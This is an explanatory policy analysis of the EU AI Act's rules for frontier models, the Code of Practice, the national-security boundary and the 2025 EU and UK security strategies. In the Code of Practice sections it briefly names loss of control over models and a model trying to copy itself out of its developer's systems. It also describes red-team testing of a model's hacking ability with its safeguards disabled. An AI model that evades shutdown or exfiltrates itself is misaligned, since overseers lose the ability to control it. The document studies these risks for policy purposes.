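# Linking frontier AI risk to the EU's defence, cybersecurity and preparedness agenda

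## The EU's rules for the most capable AI models, and where national security begins

The European Union regulates artificial intelligence through the AI Act, a law adopted in 2024. Most of it covers particular uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps run a power grid. One chapter covers general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and coding assistants, and puts extra duties on the companies that make the most capable ones. The Act classes these as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and people in AI policy call them frontier AI models.

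Since 2024, defence, cybersecurity and crisis preparedness have become central to EU politics, while critics have attacked the EU's rules for the most capable AI models as harmful to European competitiveness. Some advocates and officials replied that public authorities should oversee these models because they can help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Any such oversight has to rest on a market law, which covers threats to public security but leaves national security to each member state.

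### Which models carry the extra duties

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, includes the definition of systemic risk from Article 3(65) in *Article 55*, its copy of the law. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities at or above the level of the most advanced models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's maker to the firms that build products on it and their customers.

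The phrase about the market is there because the Union's power to pass the Act rests mainly on its power to regulate the internal market. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), which providers may follow to show that they meet their duties, opens with the same priority. Its overarching objective is first to improve the functioning of the internal market, with protection of health, safety and fundamental rights as a condition.

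According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model can enter the systemic-risk class if technical tools and benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission designates it, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Because capabilities are slow to measure and easy to dispute, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* sets the threshold for counting as a general-purpose model at all a hundred times lower, at 10^23 operations, provided that the model can generate language.

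A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can try to rebut the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm commentary. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, described the threshold as a way to capture the most advanced models, which then came from a handful of companies.

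The 10^25 threshold is becoming outdated. The independent experts who wrote the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would carry the extra duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. In July 2025 they cited estimates that hundreds of models would cross the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update it, to give providers a quick way to contest the presumption, and to look into measures other than computation. The Commission can change the figure by delegated act, which is much easier than passing a new law, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes the changes from the Digital Omnibus simplification package, still has 10^25. The security argument, which concerns bioweapons and cyberattacks, fits a dozen companies at the frontier much better than hundreds of models some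 way behind it. Covering so many models also makes it easy for critics to complain about cost.

Article 55 gives the provider of a model in the class four duties beyond those that apply to every general-purpose model. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, whether they come from development, sale or use. It must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also protect the model and the machines that hold it with adequate cybersecurity.

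None of this mentions weapons, or attacks that a model might help someone carry out. Those appear in recital 110, part of the preamble, which courts use to interpret the articles but which creates no duties of its own. According to the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, "international approaches" had so far pointed to risks including intentional misuse, problems of control when a model departs from human intent, CBRN risks such as lower barriers to designing or acquiring weapons, and offensive cyber capabilities such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The security argument's two main examples, CBRN and cyber risks, were therefore already in the law when it passed, though in the preamble.

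### The Code of Practice, step by step

The Code turned that preamble into practical instructions. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, and published the Code in July 2025 after nine months of work. Signing is voluntary, but providers that do not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting Article 55. Signatories can still be found in breach, because adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. According to the Commission's AI Act help desk, most of the relevant providers have signed.

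Every signatory must assess the same four risks for every model in the class, whatever else it finds. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls them the "specified" risks. In the wording that the Future of Life Institute reproduces they are:

- **CBRN:** enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for instance by making weapons much easier for malicious people to develop or much more harmful.
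- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who take high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

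CBRN and cyber offence risks fall naturally to interior or defence ministries. Manipulation is closer to the concerns about elections and rights that shaped much of the Act. No ministry is obviously responsible for loss of control, which differs from the misuse risks because the harm would come from the model itself, even without an attacker.

A signatory starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document on how it finds, measures and limits systemic risk. The company sets risk tiers in the Framework, describes the safeguards each tier would require, and estimates when its models will pass the highest tier any of them has reached. It must also disclose whether and how outside actors, including governments, influence its release decisions. The AI Office receives the unredacted Framework within five business days of its approval.

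The company then analyses each risk. It gathers outside information, such as past incidents and expert interviews, works out scenarios of how harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. Suggested tests include human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a dangerous task with the model than without it, and proxy tests that stand in for classified material. Testers must draw out at least as much of the model's ability as the relevant criminals could, so they need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The drafters consider 20 business days an appropriate minimum for testing most risks.

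The decision to release a model depends on the tiers. These must be measurable, refer to what the model can do, and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. A company must use tiers for the four specified risks, but may use other criteria for other risks if tiers don't suit them. It then applies a safety margin, in case tests missed something or safeguards fail, and releases the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests frontier models, has drafted a template framework that works the same way, in which a developer compares its results with the tiers and then weighs its safeguards against the measured risk.

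The weak point is that the drafters specified what a tier must look like but let each signatory set its level, subject to justifying the choice to the AI Office. Strict and lax developers can therefore both follow the procedure, and whether lax levels stand depends on how hard the AI Office pushes back.

External evaluation is the main check on this. Qualified testers with no financial or managerial dependence on the company must evaluate the model alongside the internal team. A company may skip external testing if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must count the missing test as added uncertainty. Companies may find this second exception useful because few testers qualify. The European Commission conceded in its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that most leading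 organisations doing such tests before release are based outside the EU.

If the risk is too high, the company adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. The Code lists several examples of safeguards, including filtering the training data, monitoring what users ask, training the model to refuse certain requests, and staging access. Staged access, which policy papers now tend to call structured access, means opening the model to vetted users first and to more people as evidence comes in, or withholding its parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model), since anyone who downloaded them could run it. Staged access is only an example, so a provider may choose another safeguard that works.

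The company must also protect the model against theft, but the minimum standard is modest for a text that people now cite as a security instrument. The company must defend against a non-state group comparable to ten experienced professionals, with several months and a budget of up to EUR 1 million, and against insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems. It has to defend against a foreign intelligence service only if it lists one among the "other expected threat actors".

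The company records all of this in a Model Report, which the AI Office should have by the time the model goes on sale. The company explains why it finds the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning. It attaches test results with random samples of the model's output, describes the risk with and without safeguards, and includes the external evaluators' reports. For its most capable models, it must send an update at least every six months, with a few exceptions. It may redact information only where national security laws that apply to it require this. Most frontier developers are outside the EU and the largest are American, so this exception would mainly protect American secrets from a European regulator.

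### An example: a model that turns out to be good at hacking

Suppose a company is halfway through training a model when a routine automated test shows that the model finds and exploits software flaws far better than its predecessor did. The company has already notified the Commission that the model will pass the computing threshold. Under the Code, the company must now widen its testing, and it must run the full assessment before release regardless of this result.

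Cyber offence is a specified risk, so the company must include it. The company writes scenarios, such as a criminal gang using the model to find an unpatched flaw in hospital software and build the attack. Its own team and an outside team then test the model on simulated networks, with its refusals disabled and with the tools a gang could plausibly give it. In this example, the model breaks into a simulated company network without human help, an ability the Framework had named as a tier that calls for strong safeguards.

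The company is not allowed to release the model as it stands. It trains the model to refuse requests for help with attacks, filters inputs and outputs, and for the first months limits access to security firms and operators of critical infrastructure whose identity it has checked. It does not release the parameters. It then has people try to get round these safeguards, and repeats the assessment. If a determined tester can still get the model to produce a working attack, the filter offers little protection and the company relies more on vetting users.

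Once satisfied, the company sends the AI Office its Model Report, with the outside team's findings. The report might list conditions that would invalidate the company's reasoning, such as a publicly known trick that defeats the model's refusals, or the model's release to the general public. The company does not need the AI Office's permission at any step in this sequence. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days late.

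If the gang steals a vetted customer's login and uses the model for a serious breach, the company has five days from learning of the model's involvement to file a first report. The deadline is two days if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, ten days if someone dies, and fifteen days if it seriously harms health, property or the environment. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

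### What the Commission can do to a provider

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the year between those dates as a grace period for working with the AI Office. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

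The European Commission has considerable powers on paper. It says it can request information, request access to a model to evaluate it, require measures against a risk, fine the provider, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in effect private talks with the companies, and to keep its formal powers in reserve.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists four grounds: breaking the rules, withholding or falsifying requested information, ignoring a required measure, and refusing access for an evaluation. In each case the provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. The 3% limit is the higher one for any company with turnover above EUR 500 million, so a company with EUR 20 billion in turnover risks a fine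 of up to EUR 600 million.

The 7% ceiling that some accounts of the AI Act give instead is for practices that the Act bans outright. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a law firm's guide, places it under Article 99, with a flat alternative of EUR 35 million. A company that releases a dangerous model without proper assessment faces less than half that percentage.

The Commission holds all these powers. National authorities receive some incident reports, but a government worried about a particular frontier model has no power under this chapter to fine the maker or withdraw the model from the market, so it has to persuade the AI Office to act.

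### Where national security begins

Article 2(3) of the AI Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, sets the limit. It leaves member states' competences on national security untouched and excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a ministry or a private contractor does the work. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, lawmakers justified the military and defence exclusion by the special character of defence policy and by Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state.

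The exclusion grew during the negotiations. The Commission's first draft excluded only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", according to *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022) by ECNL, a civil-society group that was proposing an amendment to clarify the scope. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an analysis on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, dates the final wording to the last stage of talks between Parliament, Council and Commission.

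The exclusion refers to AI systems, the finished products, while Article 55 binds the makers of models. On a plain reading, a company that sells one model both to the public and to an army still owes the AI Office the same Model Report, and only the army's own software built on the model is exempt. It is less clear whether Article 55 would cover a model made solely for an army. The exclusion also depends on a system's purpose, not on what it might endanger, so a public chatbot that could help someone attack a power grid stays under the Act, however grave the danger to the state.

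The Union can therefore regulate a model that threatens national security. The difficulty starts when somebody has to respond to the threat. If the hospital attack in the example turns out to be the work of a foreign intelligence service, the model's maker must still send the AI Office an incident report. But the member state is responsible for the investigation and any retaliation, and it controls most of what its national services learn about the attacker. It is hard to see how the AI Office could make a service share what it knows about the model.

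The line between public and national security is blurry. The definition of systemic risk includes harm to *public* security, where the Union can legislate, while Article 2(3) protects *national* security, where it mostly cannot. According to Verfassungsblog, the Act does too little to account for such complications, which risks further legal uncertainty. A criminal gang's ransomware attack on a hospital is plainly a public security matter. If the gang works for a hostile government, two national ministries could classify the same attack differently, and the choice would affect how much information about it EU institutions could see.

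Advocates of the security argument therefore face a trade-off in how they describe frontier AI. Calling it a matter of national security brings in defence and interior ministries, which are influential in most governments, but it also invites the objection that national security is a matter for member states and a Commission office should stay out of it. The terms "public security", "critical infrastructure" and "product safety" are less dramatic but give the AI Office firmer legal ground.

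### Which ministers sit where

National governments decide EU law in the Council, jointly with the elected Parliament. The Council is legally a single body, but it meets in formations, each made up of the ministers responsible for its subject.

| Council formation | Ministers who attend | Business that touches frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Transport, Telecommunications and Energy (telecoms session) | Digital or telecoms ministers | The AI Act and much cybersecurity law |
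| Competitiveness | Economy, industry and research ministers | Internal market, industrial policy, research funding |
| Economic and Financial Affairs | Finance ministers | Investment, financial stability, resilience of banks |
| Justice and Home Affairs | Interior and justice ministers | Cybercrime, terrorism, civil protection |
| Foreign Affairs | Foreign ministers, with separate sessions for defence ministers | Sanctions, cyber diplomacy, military capabilities |
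| Employment, Social Policy, Health and Consumer Affairs | Health ministers, in the health session | Pandemics and other health emergencies |
| General Affairs | Ministers for European affairs | Files that cut across the others, and the EU's long-term budget |

The Council's telecoms formation, where digital ministers meet, handled the AI Act and gave it final approval in May 2024. Some countries have a digital ministry, while others leave the subject to the economy ministry, which is receptive to complaints about competitiveness. Amending the Act takes a qualified majority of states (at least 55% of them, with at least 65% of the EU's population) and Parliament's agreement, whereas foreign and defence policy mostly requires unanimity. Defence ministers who agreed that frontier models were dangerous could not easily change the AI Act from their own meeting. Each would have to persuade the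 minister responsible for digital policy at home.

The filing codes on Council documents roughly indicate who sees a text. The European Commission sent its July 2026 cybersecurity plan to all governments, and the codes on the cover include those for telecoms, cyber issues, justice and home affairs, external relations and data protection. There are also codes for the committee on internal security and the Political and Security Committee, where ambassadors prepare foreign and defence policy. There is no code for the finance or competitiveness ministers.

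## 2024 to spring 2025: Europe's new security strategies and what they said about AI

Within two weeks in spring 2025, the European Commission published a White Paper on defence, a strategy for crises of every kind and a strategy for internal security. It aimed them mostly at defence, finance and interior ministries, whereas digital ministers had handled the AI Act. The texts contain a fair amount about AI as a technology that Europe should own and use, but very little about its dangers.

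### The war in Ukraine, doubts about the United States and the Niinistö report

Security moved up the EU's agenda mainly because of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Member states increased their defence spending by more than 31% between 2021 and 2024, to EUR 326 billion or 1.9% of the EU's combined GDP, according to the European Commission's *Joint White Paper for European Defence Readiness 2030* (2025). Doubt about American protection was the second reason. The Commission wrote that the United States considered itself "over-committed in Europe" and wanted to reduce its role as the main guarantor of European security, and that this was happening faster than many had expected.

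Finland, which has a long border with Russia, proposed an EU preparedness strategy in March 2024, hoping to export its own expertise, according to the Wilson Center's *Niinistö Report*. That month, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen asked Sauli Niinistö, a former Finnish president, to assess how the EU could prepare better for civilian and military crises. His 165-page report, *Safer Together*, came out on 30 October 2024. It contains around 80 recommendations, according to European Sources Online's *Safer Together*.

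The German Marshall Fund's *Prepared Union* highlights Niinistö's findings that the EU had no plan of its own for armed aggression against a member state and lacked the operational capacity to coordinate and mobilise its resources. However, Iso-Markku and Helwig (2024), in *The Niinistö report on preparedness*, a comment for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, judged that his proposals would bring only minor adjustments to the way the EU works. Much of what Finland does to prepare at home depends on powers that member states have not given to the EU.

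AI was not an obvious headline topic of the Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic's *Safer Together* (2024). Its open-ended list of the fields it covers includes cybersecurity, hybrid threats (hostile acts short of open war, such as sabotage), disinformation, space and food security, but does not name AI.

Niinistö's report was the last of three special reports that shaped the new Commission's programme, after Enrico Letta's on the single market and Mario Draghi's on competitiveness (Kozioł 2025, *EU Unprepared for Crises*). Security and competitiveness therefore reached the Commission as parallel priorities, and officials could pursue both without deciding which should take priority when they conflicted. The European Commission's *Strengthening Europe's civil and military preparedness and readiness* named the two texts that would draw on Niinistö's findings, a preparedness strategy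 and a White Paper on defence.

### ReArm Europe and the defence White Paper

The White Paper came first, on 19 March 2025. Andrius Kubilius, the EU's first defence commissioner, led the work, and the Commission published it jointly with Kaja Kallas, the High Representative for foreign affairs. It aimed for a strong European defence by 2030 at the latest and explained how governments could pay for it under a plan called ReArm Europe.

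Little of the headline figure of EUR 800 billion over four years is EU money. Up to EUR 150 billion would be loans to governments, backed by the EU budget, through an instrument called SAFE. Governments would use the loans to buy equipment jointly, with at least two countries in each purchase. Most of the remaining EUR 650 billion would be national spending that EU budget rules would otherwise have discouraged. The European Commission proposed that all governments activate an escape clause, which would let them spend up to 1.5% of GDP more on defence for four years. The total depended on a projection of how many would do so. The plan also covered regional funds, the European Investment Bank and private capital.

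The money came with a preference for European suppliers. Defence Industry Europe's *European Commission unveils White Paper and ReArm Europe Plan* quotes von der Leyen at the launch: "We must buy more European." SAFE was to have stricter eligibility conditions for complex systems than for ammunition, and the Commission gave AI and air defence as its two examples of complex systems.

The White Paper lists seven areas in which European armies lack important capabilities, including artillery, ammunition and air defence. The sixth is "AI, Quantum, Cyber & Electronic Warfare", which includes "defence applications using military AI". The Commission also named AI among a few technologies that are key to both economic growth and military superiority. It saw an opening for Europe "to excel in robot weapons and the software required to power them", but a narrow one, because rivals were investing heavily.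 It promised a roadmap for armament technology, starting with AI and quantum computing. The official summary by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), *White Paper for European Defence*, also gives AI as an example of an innovation worth investing in to deter adversaries.

All of this concerns AI that Europe would own and use against others, and most of it falls under the AI Act's military exclusion. The European Commission did observe that the line between civilian and defence technology is blurred in advanced fields. It concluded from this that civilian start-ups could help armies, but did not conclude that civilian models with military uses need monitoring.

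The passage on cyber capabilities is the most awkward for advocates of the security argument. The Commission wanted a voluntary scheme to support member states' offensive cyber capabilities, as a deterrent. A defence ministry can consistently want such tools under state command and fear a company accidentally selling them to the public. But a ministry seeking offensive cyber tools also has a reason to see a model that is good at hacking as an asset, and it could use the security argument to demand access to the model as easily as to demand oversight of it.

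The White Paper also promised that the Commission would propose a "Defence Omnibus" by June 2025 to simplify defence rules and deal with general EU rules that slow down the arms industry. It did not name the AI Act in that passage, but it presented EU regulation as one of the obstacles to rearmament.

The Council's cover note on the *Joint White Paper for European Defence Readiness 2030* (Council of the EU, 2025) has eleven filing codes, which show the paper's audience, including those for the defence industry, politico-military affairs, competitiveness, the budget, and economic and financial affairs. None covers telecoms or digital policy, so the paper did not reach the officials who deal with the AI Act through them.

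### The Preparedness Union Strategy

A week later, on 26 March, the Commission and Kallas published the *European Preparedness Union Strategy* (2025). Hadja Lahbib, the commissioner for preparedness and crisis management, was in charge of it. The strategy aimed for an EU able to anticipate and manage threats and hazards "independently of their nature or origin". This is known as an all-hazards approach, meaning one system for floods, pandemics, cyberattacks and war. The Commission asked the ministries responsible for civil protection (usually interior), health, energy and defence to work together.

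The preparedness strategy contains 30 key actions, and the annexed plan has 63 actions with dates up to 2028. The measure that drew the most public attention was guidance on how households could manage alone for 72 hours. Others included a strategy for stockpiles, regular EU-wide exercises, minimum requirements for essential services and a study of whether the EU needs a preparedness law. The strategy has no overall budget, and the Commission mainly called for EU funds to become more flexible. EUbusiness' *EU readies strategy to react to emerging threats and crises* (2025) quotes von der Leyen on families in flood zones and regions hit by wildfires, which suggests the kinds of crises she wanted the public to think about.

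The strategy does not mention AI, the AI Act or the AI Office. The closest it comes is a reference to "emerging disruptive technologies" in a list of subjects for cooperation with NATO. It treats cyberattacks as the work of hostile states and does not discuss the tools used to carry them out. It cites CBRN threats as a reason to stockpile medicines and equipment, but the Commission did not discuss who might find such weapons easier to make.

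In its crisis strategy, the European Commission cited other technology laws, including the NIS2 directive on the cybersecurity of essential services, the banking sector's rules on digital resilience and the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. It could easily have included the AI Act's rules on reporting serious incidents as well.

The strategy did leave room for AI. The Commission promised an EU-wide assessment of risks and threats for 2026, drawing on intelligence that national services chose to share, and a "crisis dashboard" to bring existing alert systems together. Both could include a serious danger from frontier models. A new crisis coordination hub, planned for 2027, would support whichever department was in the lead "without taking over sectoral responsibilities". The AI Office, to which the strategy gave no role, would therefore presumably have kept the lead in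 a crisis caused by an AI model. Advocates could use these openings with little effort, and did so within months.

### ProtectEU, the internal security strategy

The third text, ProtectEU, went to the ministries that handle police, borders and terrorism. De La Feld (2025) reported in *After RearmEu and Readiness 2030, here comes ProtectEu* that Home Affairs Commissioner Magnus Brunner presented it on 1 April with Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen. Virkkunen's portfolio combines technology and security, and she is also responsible for the AI Office, so she was well placed to bring the AI Act into an internal security strategy.

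The European Commission's *ProtectEU* (2025) was meant to help member states counter threats through stronger laws, closer cooperation and more information sharing. Agence Europe's *European Commission presents internal security strategy for the EU* describes a new mandate for Europol, the EU police agency, as the flagship measure, with a legislative proposal due in 2026. The Commission also wanted to triple the European border and coast guard to 30,000 over time, revise the Cybersecurity Act and find lawful ways for the police to read encrypted data. It planned to draw funding from the next long-term EU budget, which governments had yet to negotiate.

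ProtectEU is the only one of the three texts in which the Commission connected AI with attackers. In the introduction it wrote that cyberattacks and foreign information manipulation were increasingly common, "exploiting new technologies like artificial intelligence". That clause makes the misuse half of the security argument, but the Commission did not explain which AI systems it meant, how much they helped attackers or what their developers ought to do. The cybersecurity chapter covers ransomware, 5G networks, cloud services and a shortage of 299,000 skilled workers, and its proposed remedies concern potential victims and their suppliers.

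AI appears twice more, both times as a capability to acquire. The European Commission wanted to put security research into practice, giving priority to technologies such as AI, and to train police and judges to use AI systems. Under technological sovereignty, it listed AI first among the strategic technologies in which Europe should build its own capabilities. In the passage on CBRN threats, it attributed the heightened risk to Russia's war and promised an action plan for 2026, again without mentioning AI.

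This text went to more ministries than the White Paper did. The Council's cover page has 38 codes, including ones for home affairs, internal security, cyber issues, telecoms, digital policy, competitiveness and research, but none for finance. Digital and interior officials therefore had one security document in common.

In ProtectEU, the Commission also promised to identify the security implications of "new and revised" initiatives from the start and throughout negotiations. *The new European internal security strategy* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, presents this mainstreaming of security as one of the strategy's aims. Taken literally, the promise meant that the Commission would have to consider the effects on security before proposing any change to the AI Act.

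### Where AI appears in the three texts

| Text | AI as a tool for armies, police or crisis services | AI in attackers' hands | Danger from the models themselves | AI Act or AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence White Paper | Yes, as a priority military capability | Only as rival states' military technology | No | Not mentioned |
| Preparedness Union Strategy | No | No | No | Not mentioned |
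| ProtectEU (chapters on governance, threat analysis, police capabilities and hybrid threats) | Yes, for police and courts | Yes, in cyberattacks and information manipulation | No | Not mentioned |

There are innocent explanations for the last two columns. The duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply and the Code of Practice was unfinished, so the Commission had no working system of oversight to point to. Different departments wrote the texts, and officials tend to cite the laws they administer.

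The interior ministries had another reason to overlook it. They knew the AI Act mainly as a law about their own tools, because it restricts practices such as live facial recognition by the police. Mafart (2025), in a brief on EU internal security policy for the Jacques Delors Institute, mentions the Act as important because it affects the work of law enforcement agencies. An official who saw the Act that way had little reason to think of it as protection against bioweapons or hackers. Advocates who wanted the ministries' support first had to point them to a different chapter of the law.

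### Britain renames its AI Safety Institute

The British government had linked frontier models to security a few weeks earlier. On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle changed the name of the state body that tests frontier models from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute.

According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would have a new criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office on issues such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the defence ministry's science laboratory to assess risks from frontier AI, and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre. In a letter of 24 February to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) added that he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing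 models from any country, open or closed.

The institute's remit no longer covered bias and freedom of speech, which Kyle left to other programmes in his department. Accounts differ on how much this changed. According to eWeek, the government founded the institute in November 2023 to explore "all the risks". *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) noted that its concerns then included misinformation and bias as well as weapons and loss of control. But Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Both accounts can be true if the original remit was always broader than the work. In that case, the new name mostly made the staff's existing work clearer to outsiders, including ministers at a security conference.

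Loss of control remained a concern, though the emphasis on crime makes this easy to miss. In a written statement to Parliament, also on 24 February, Kyle (2025) cited the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, on the possibility that risks would come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. None of the three EU texts published over the following weeks includes an equivalent sentence in its sections on threats.

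Critics disliked the change for two reasons. LBC's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* (2025) reported fears that the government was "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'". The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign of growing government interest in using frontier AI for defence and national security, and argued that the models' own cyber vulnerabilities made such uses a security threat. This second criticism also applies to the EU's White Paper, since armies that adopt these models take on their vulnerabilities.

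Kyle presented security as compatible with growth. On the day of the renaming he also announced an agreement with the American developer Anthropic on using AI in public services, and argued that the institute's work would raise public confidence in AI and so increase its use across the economy. His task was easier than the Commission's because the institute tested models in partnership with the companies and had no equivalent of Article 55, so it imposed no legal duties that industry might resent.

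The Commission could not have made the same trade-off as Britain by renaming the AI Office, because the office's remit over systemic risk includes fundamental rights. Only Parliament and the Council together could narrow that remit.

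## 2025: the argument for treating frontier models as a security matter

The strategies of spring 2025 left room for frontier AI without mentioning it, and think tanks and campaigners began filling the gap. Several of them knew the AI Act well. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (Farrell and Emborg, 2024) had already explained the Code to outsiders. Farrell and Emborg wrote it while working for two of the groups involved, Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute.

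Their argument has five premises:

1. Frontier models give real help to people who want to carry out cyberattacks or build weapons.
2. The resulting harm crosses borders.
3. Checking a model before its release prevents damage that defenders could not undo later.
4. The AI Office is the right body to oversee the checks.
5. Ministries that reject regulation as a cost will accept it as protection.

Advocates seldom wrote down the premise about ministries, which is a political bet. The other premises appear in various combinations in documents from 2025 and early 2026. Most of the demands in these documents were modest, such as more staff, earlier reports, independent tests and research funding.

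### The Centre for Future Generations and its twenty options

*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* was the most elaborate attempt to link AI with preparedness. In it, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) called for a European preparedness plan for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank that studies emerging technologies, published it in December 2025 with RAND Europe, a policy research institute. According to RAND Europe, the two organisations started the project themselves and funded it from their own income, gifts and grants.

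The policy options came in a second report, the Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness*, by Janků, Bogerd and colleagues. It probably dates from the following weeks, since it describes India's AI summit of February 2026 as upcoming. Three of its six authors had also worked on the first report.

They started with more than forty possible measures and tested them against five futures: AI progress levels off, a few companies dominate the field, the United States and China race each other, governments cooperate after a serious incident, or AI systems begin to automate their own development. They kept measures that would help in several of these futures, were feasible, and fitted together.

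Seven of the centre's staff independently scored each measure from 1 to 3 for urgency, political tractability (how ready governments were to act) and difficulty. They also noted where a measure might backfire, and each voted for a top ten. A measure was flagged as potentially controversial if three or more scorers saw serious risks from it in a particular future.

The centre fairly called the scores indicative. The same organisation wrote the scenarios, compiled the longlist and supplied all the scorers, so a high score for tractability is a think tank's guess about what governments will accept. The centre also said it preferred feasible measures to politically difficult ones. This may be why it did not propose a permit for releasing frontier models, although its list did include a single EU capital market, which had the lowest possible score for tractability.

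The final twenty fall under three headings. Build has six options on competitiveness, including capital, computing power and the hiring of experts. Defend has seven on digital sovereignty, and Lead has seven on Europe's influence over how the world governs AI. These are the options closest to frontier models and their dangers:

| Option | Heading | Urgency | Political tractability | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
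| Deploy AI-powered cyber defence | Defend | Very urgent | High | Moderate |
| Fund research to protect models against misuse | Defend | Very urgent | Medium | High |
| Build high-security data centres | Defend | Urgent | Medium | High |
| Invest in basic AI safety science | Lead | Very urgent | High | Low |
| Promote the Code of Practice as a global baseline | Lead | Urgent | High | Low |
| Streamline EU digital regulation | Lead | Urgent | Medium | Moderate |

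The Centre for Future Generations put the EU's rules for models under Lead rather than Defend, where readers would expect to find a security case for the AI Act. One of the two options under Lead is to offer the Code's safety chapter to other countries as a template. As part of that option, the centre also suggested raising the 10^25 threshold and giving the AI Office enough resources to enforce the rules. The other option is to simplify EU digital law, and the centre considered the Digital Omnibus a suitable way to do this as long as substantive protections stayed in place.

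The centre warned governments against choosing only some of the measures, because the measures depend on one another. A defence ministry could still carry out everything under Defend, from secure data centres to cyber defence, without taking a position on model oversight.

The Centre for Future Generations argued more directly for oversight in *Strengthening AI trustworthiness*, part of a series on ten technologies for European security. It observed that developers mostly test their own models, which is a conflict of interest. Outside testers who depend on a company's goodwill for access also have a reason to be lenient. The centre therefore wanted testers who were independent of developers and backed by enforceable regulation.

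Even there, much of the case was economic. The centre compared a possible AI disaster to the Chernobyl accident, after which nuclear power stagnated for decades, and estimated that testing AI could bring in EUR 80 billion a year by 2030. It assumed that testing would make up about a third of a wider market, which it thought might be worth between EUR 81 billion and EUR 810 billion.

### What the other groups asked for

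In September 2025, the European Policy Centre, another Brussels think tank, published *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, an analysis of the Code. In it, Torchio and Goodgeri (2025) warned that lax rules could help malicious actors hack or develop CBRN weapons. They thanked experts from Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute for their contributions.

They wanted the AI Office to revise the Code by 2027 to require companies to send interim reports before release, and to restore the whistleblower protection dropped from the final text. They also asked the Commission to hire more technical experts, pointing out that Britain's AI Security Institute had 250 employees. Weapons and hacking were only one of their concerns, along with copyright, discrimination and the influence of industry lobbyists.

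Seven months later, the same think tank published *Preparedness can't wait* (Świeboda, 2026), a brief devoted entirely to security. Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Świeboda called for independent assessment of frontier models before commercial release, including their ability to find and exploit flaws. He also wanted developers to test these models with trusted partners, such as the AI Office, and asked the Commission to work with industry on faster patching.

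Świeboda also reported on an open letter that Pour Demain, an AI policy non-profit, published on 15 April 2026. In it, eight AI safety groups asked the Commission to strengthen the AI Office's expertise, noting that only 36 of the office's roughly 140 staff worked in its safety unit. A Commission spokesperson replied that the office had built "state-of-the-art model evaluation capacity".

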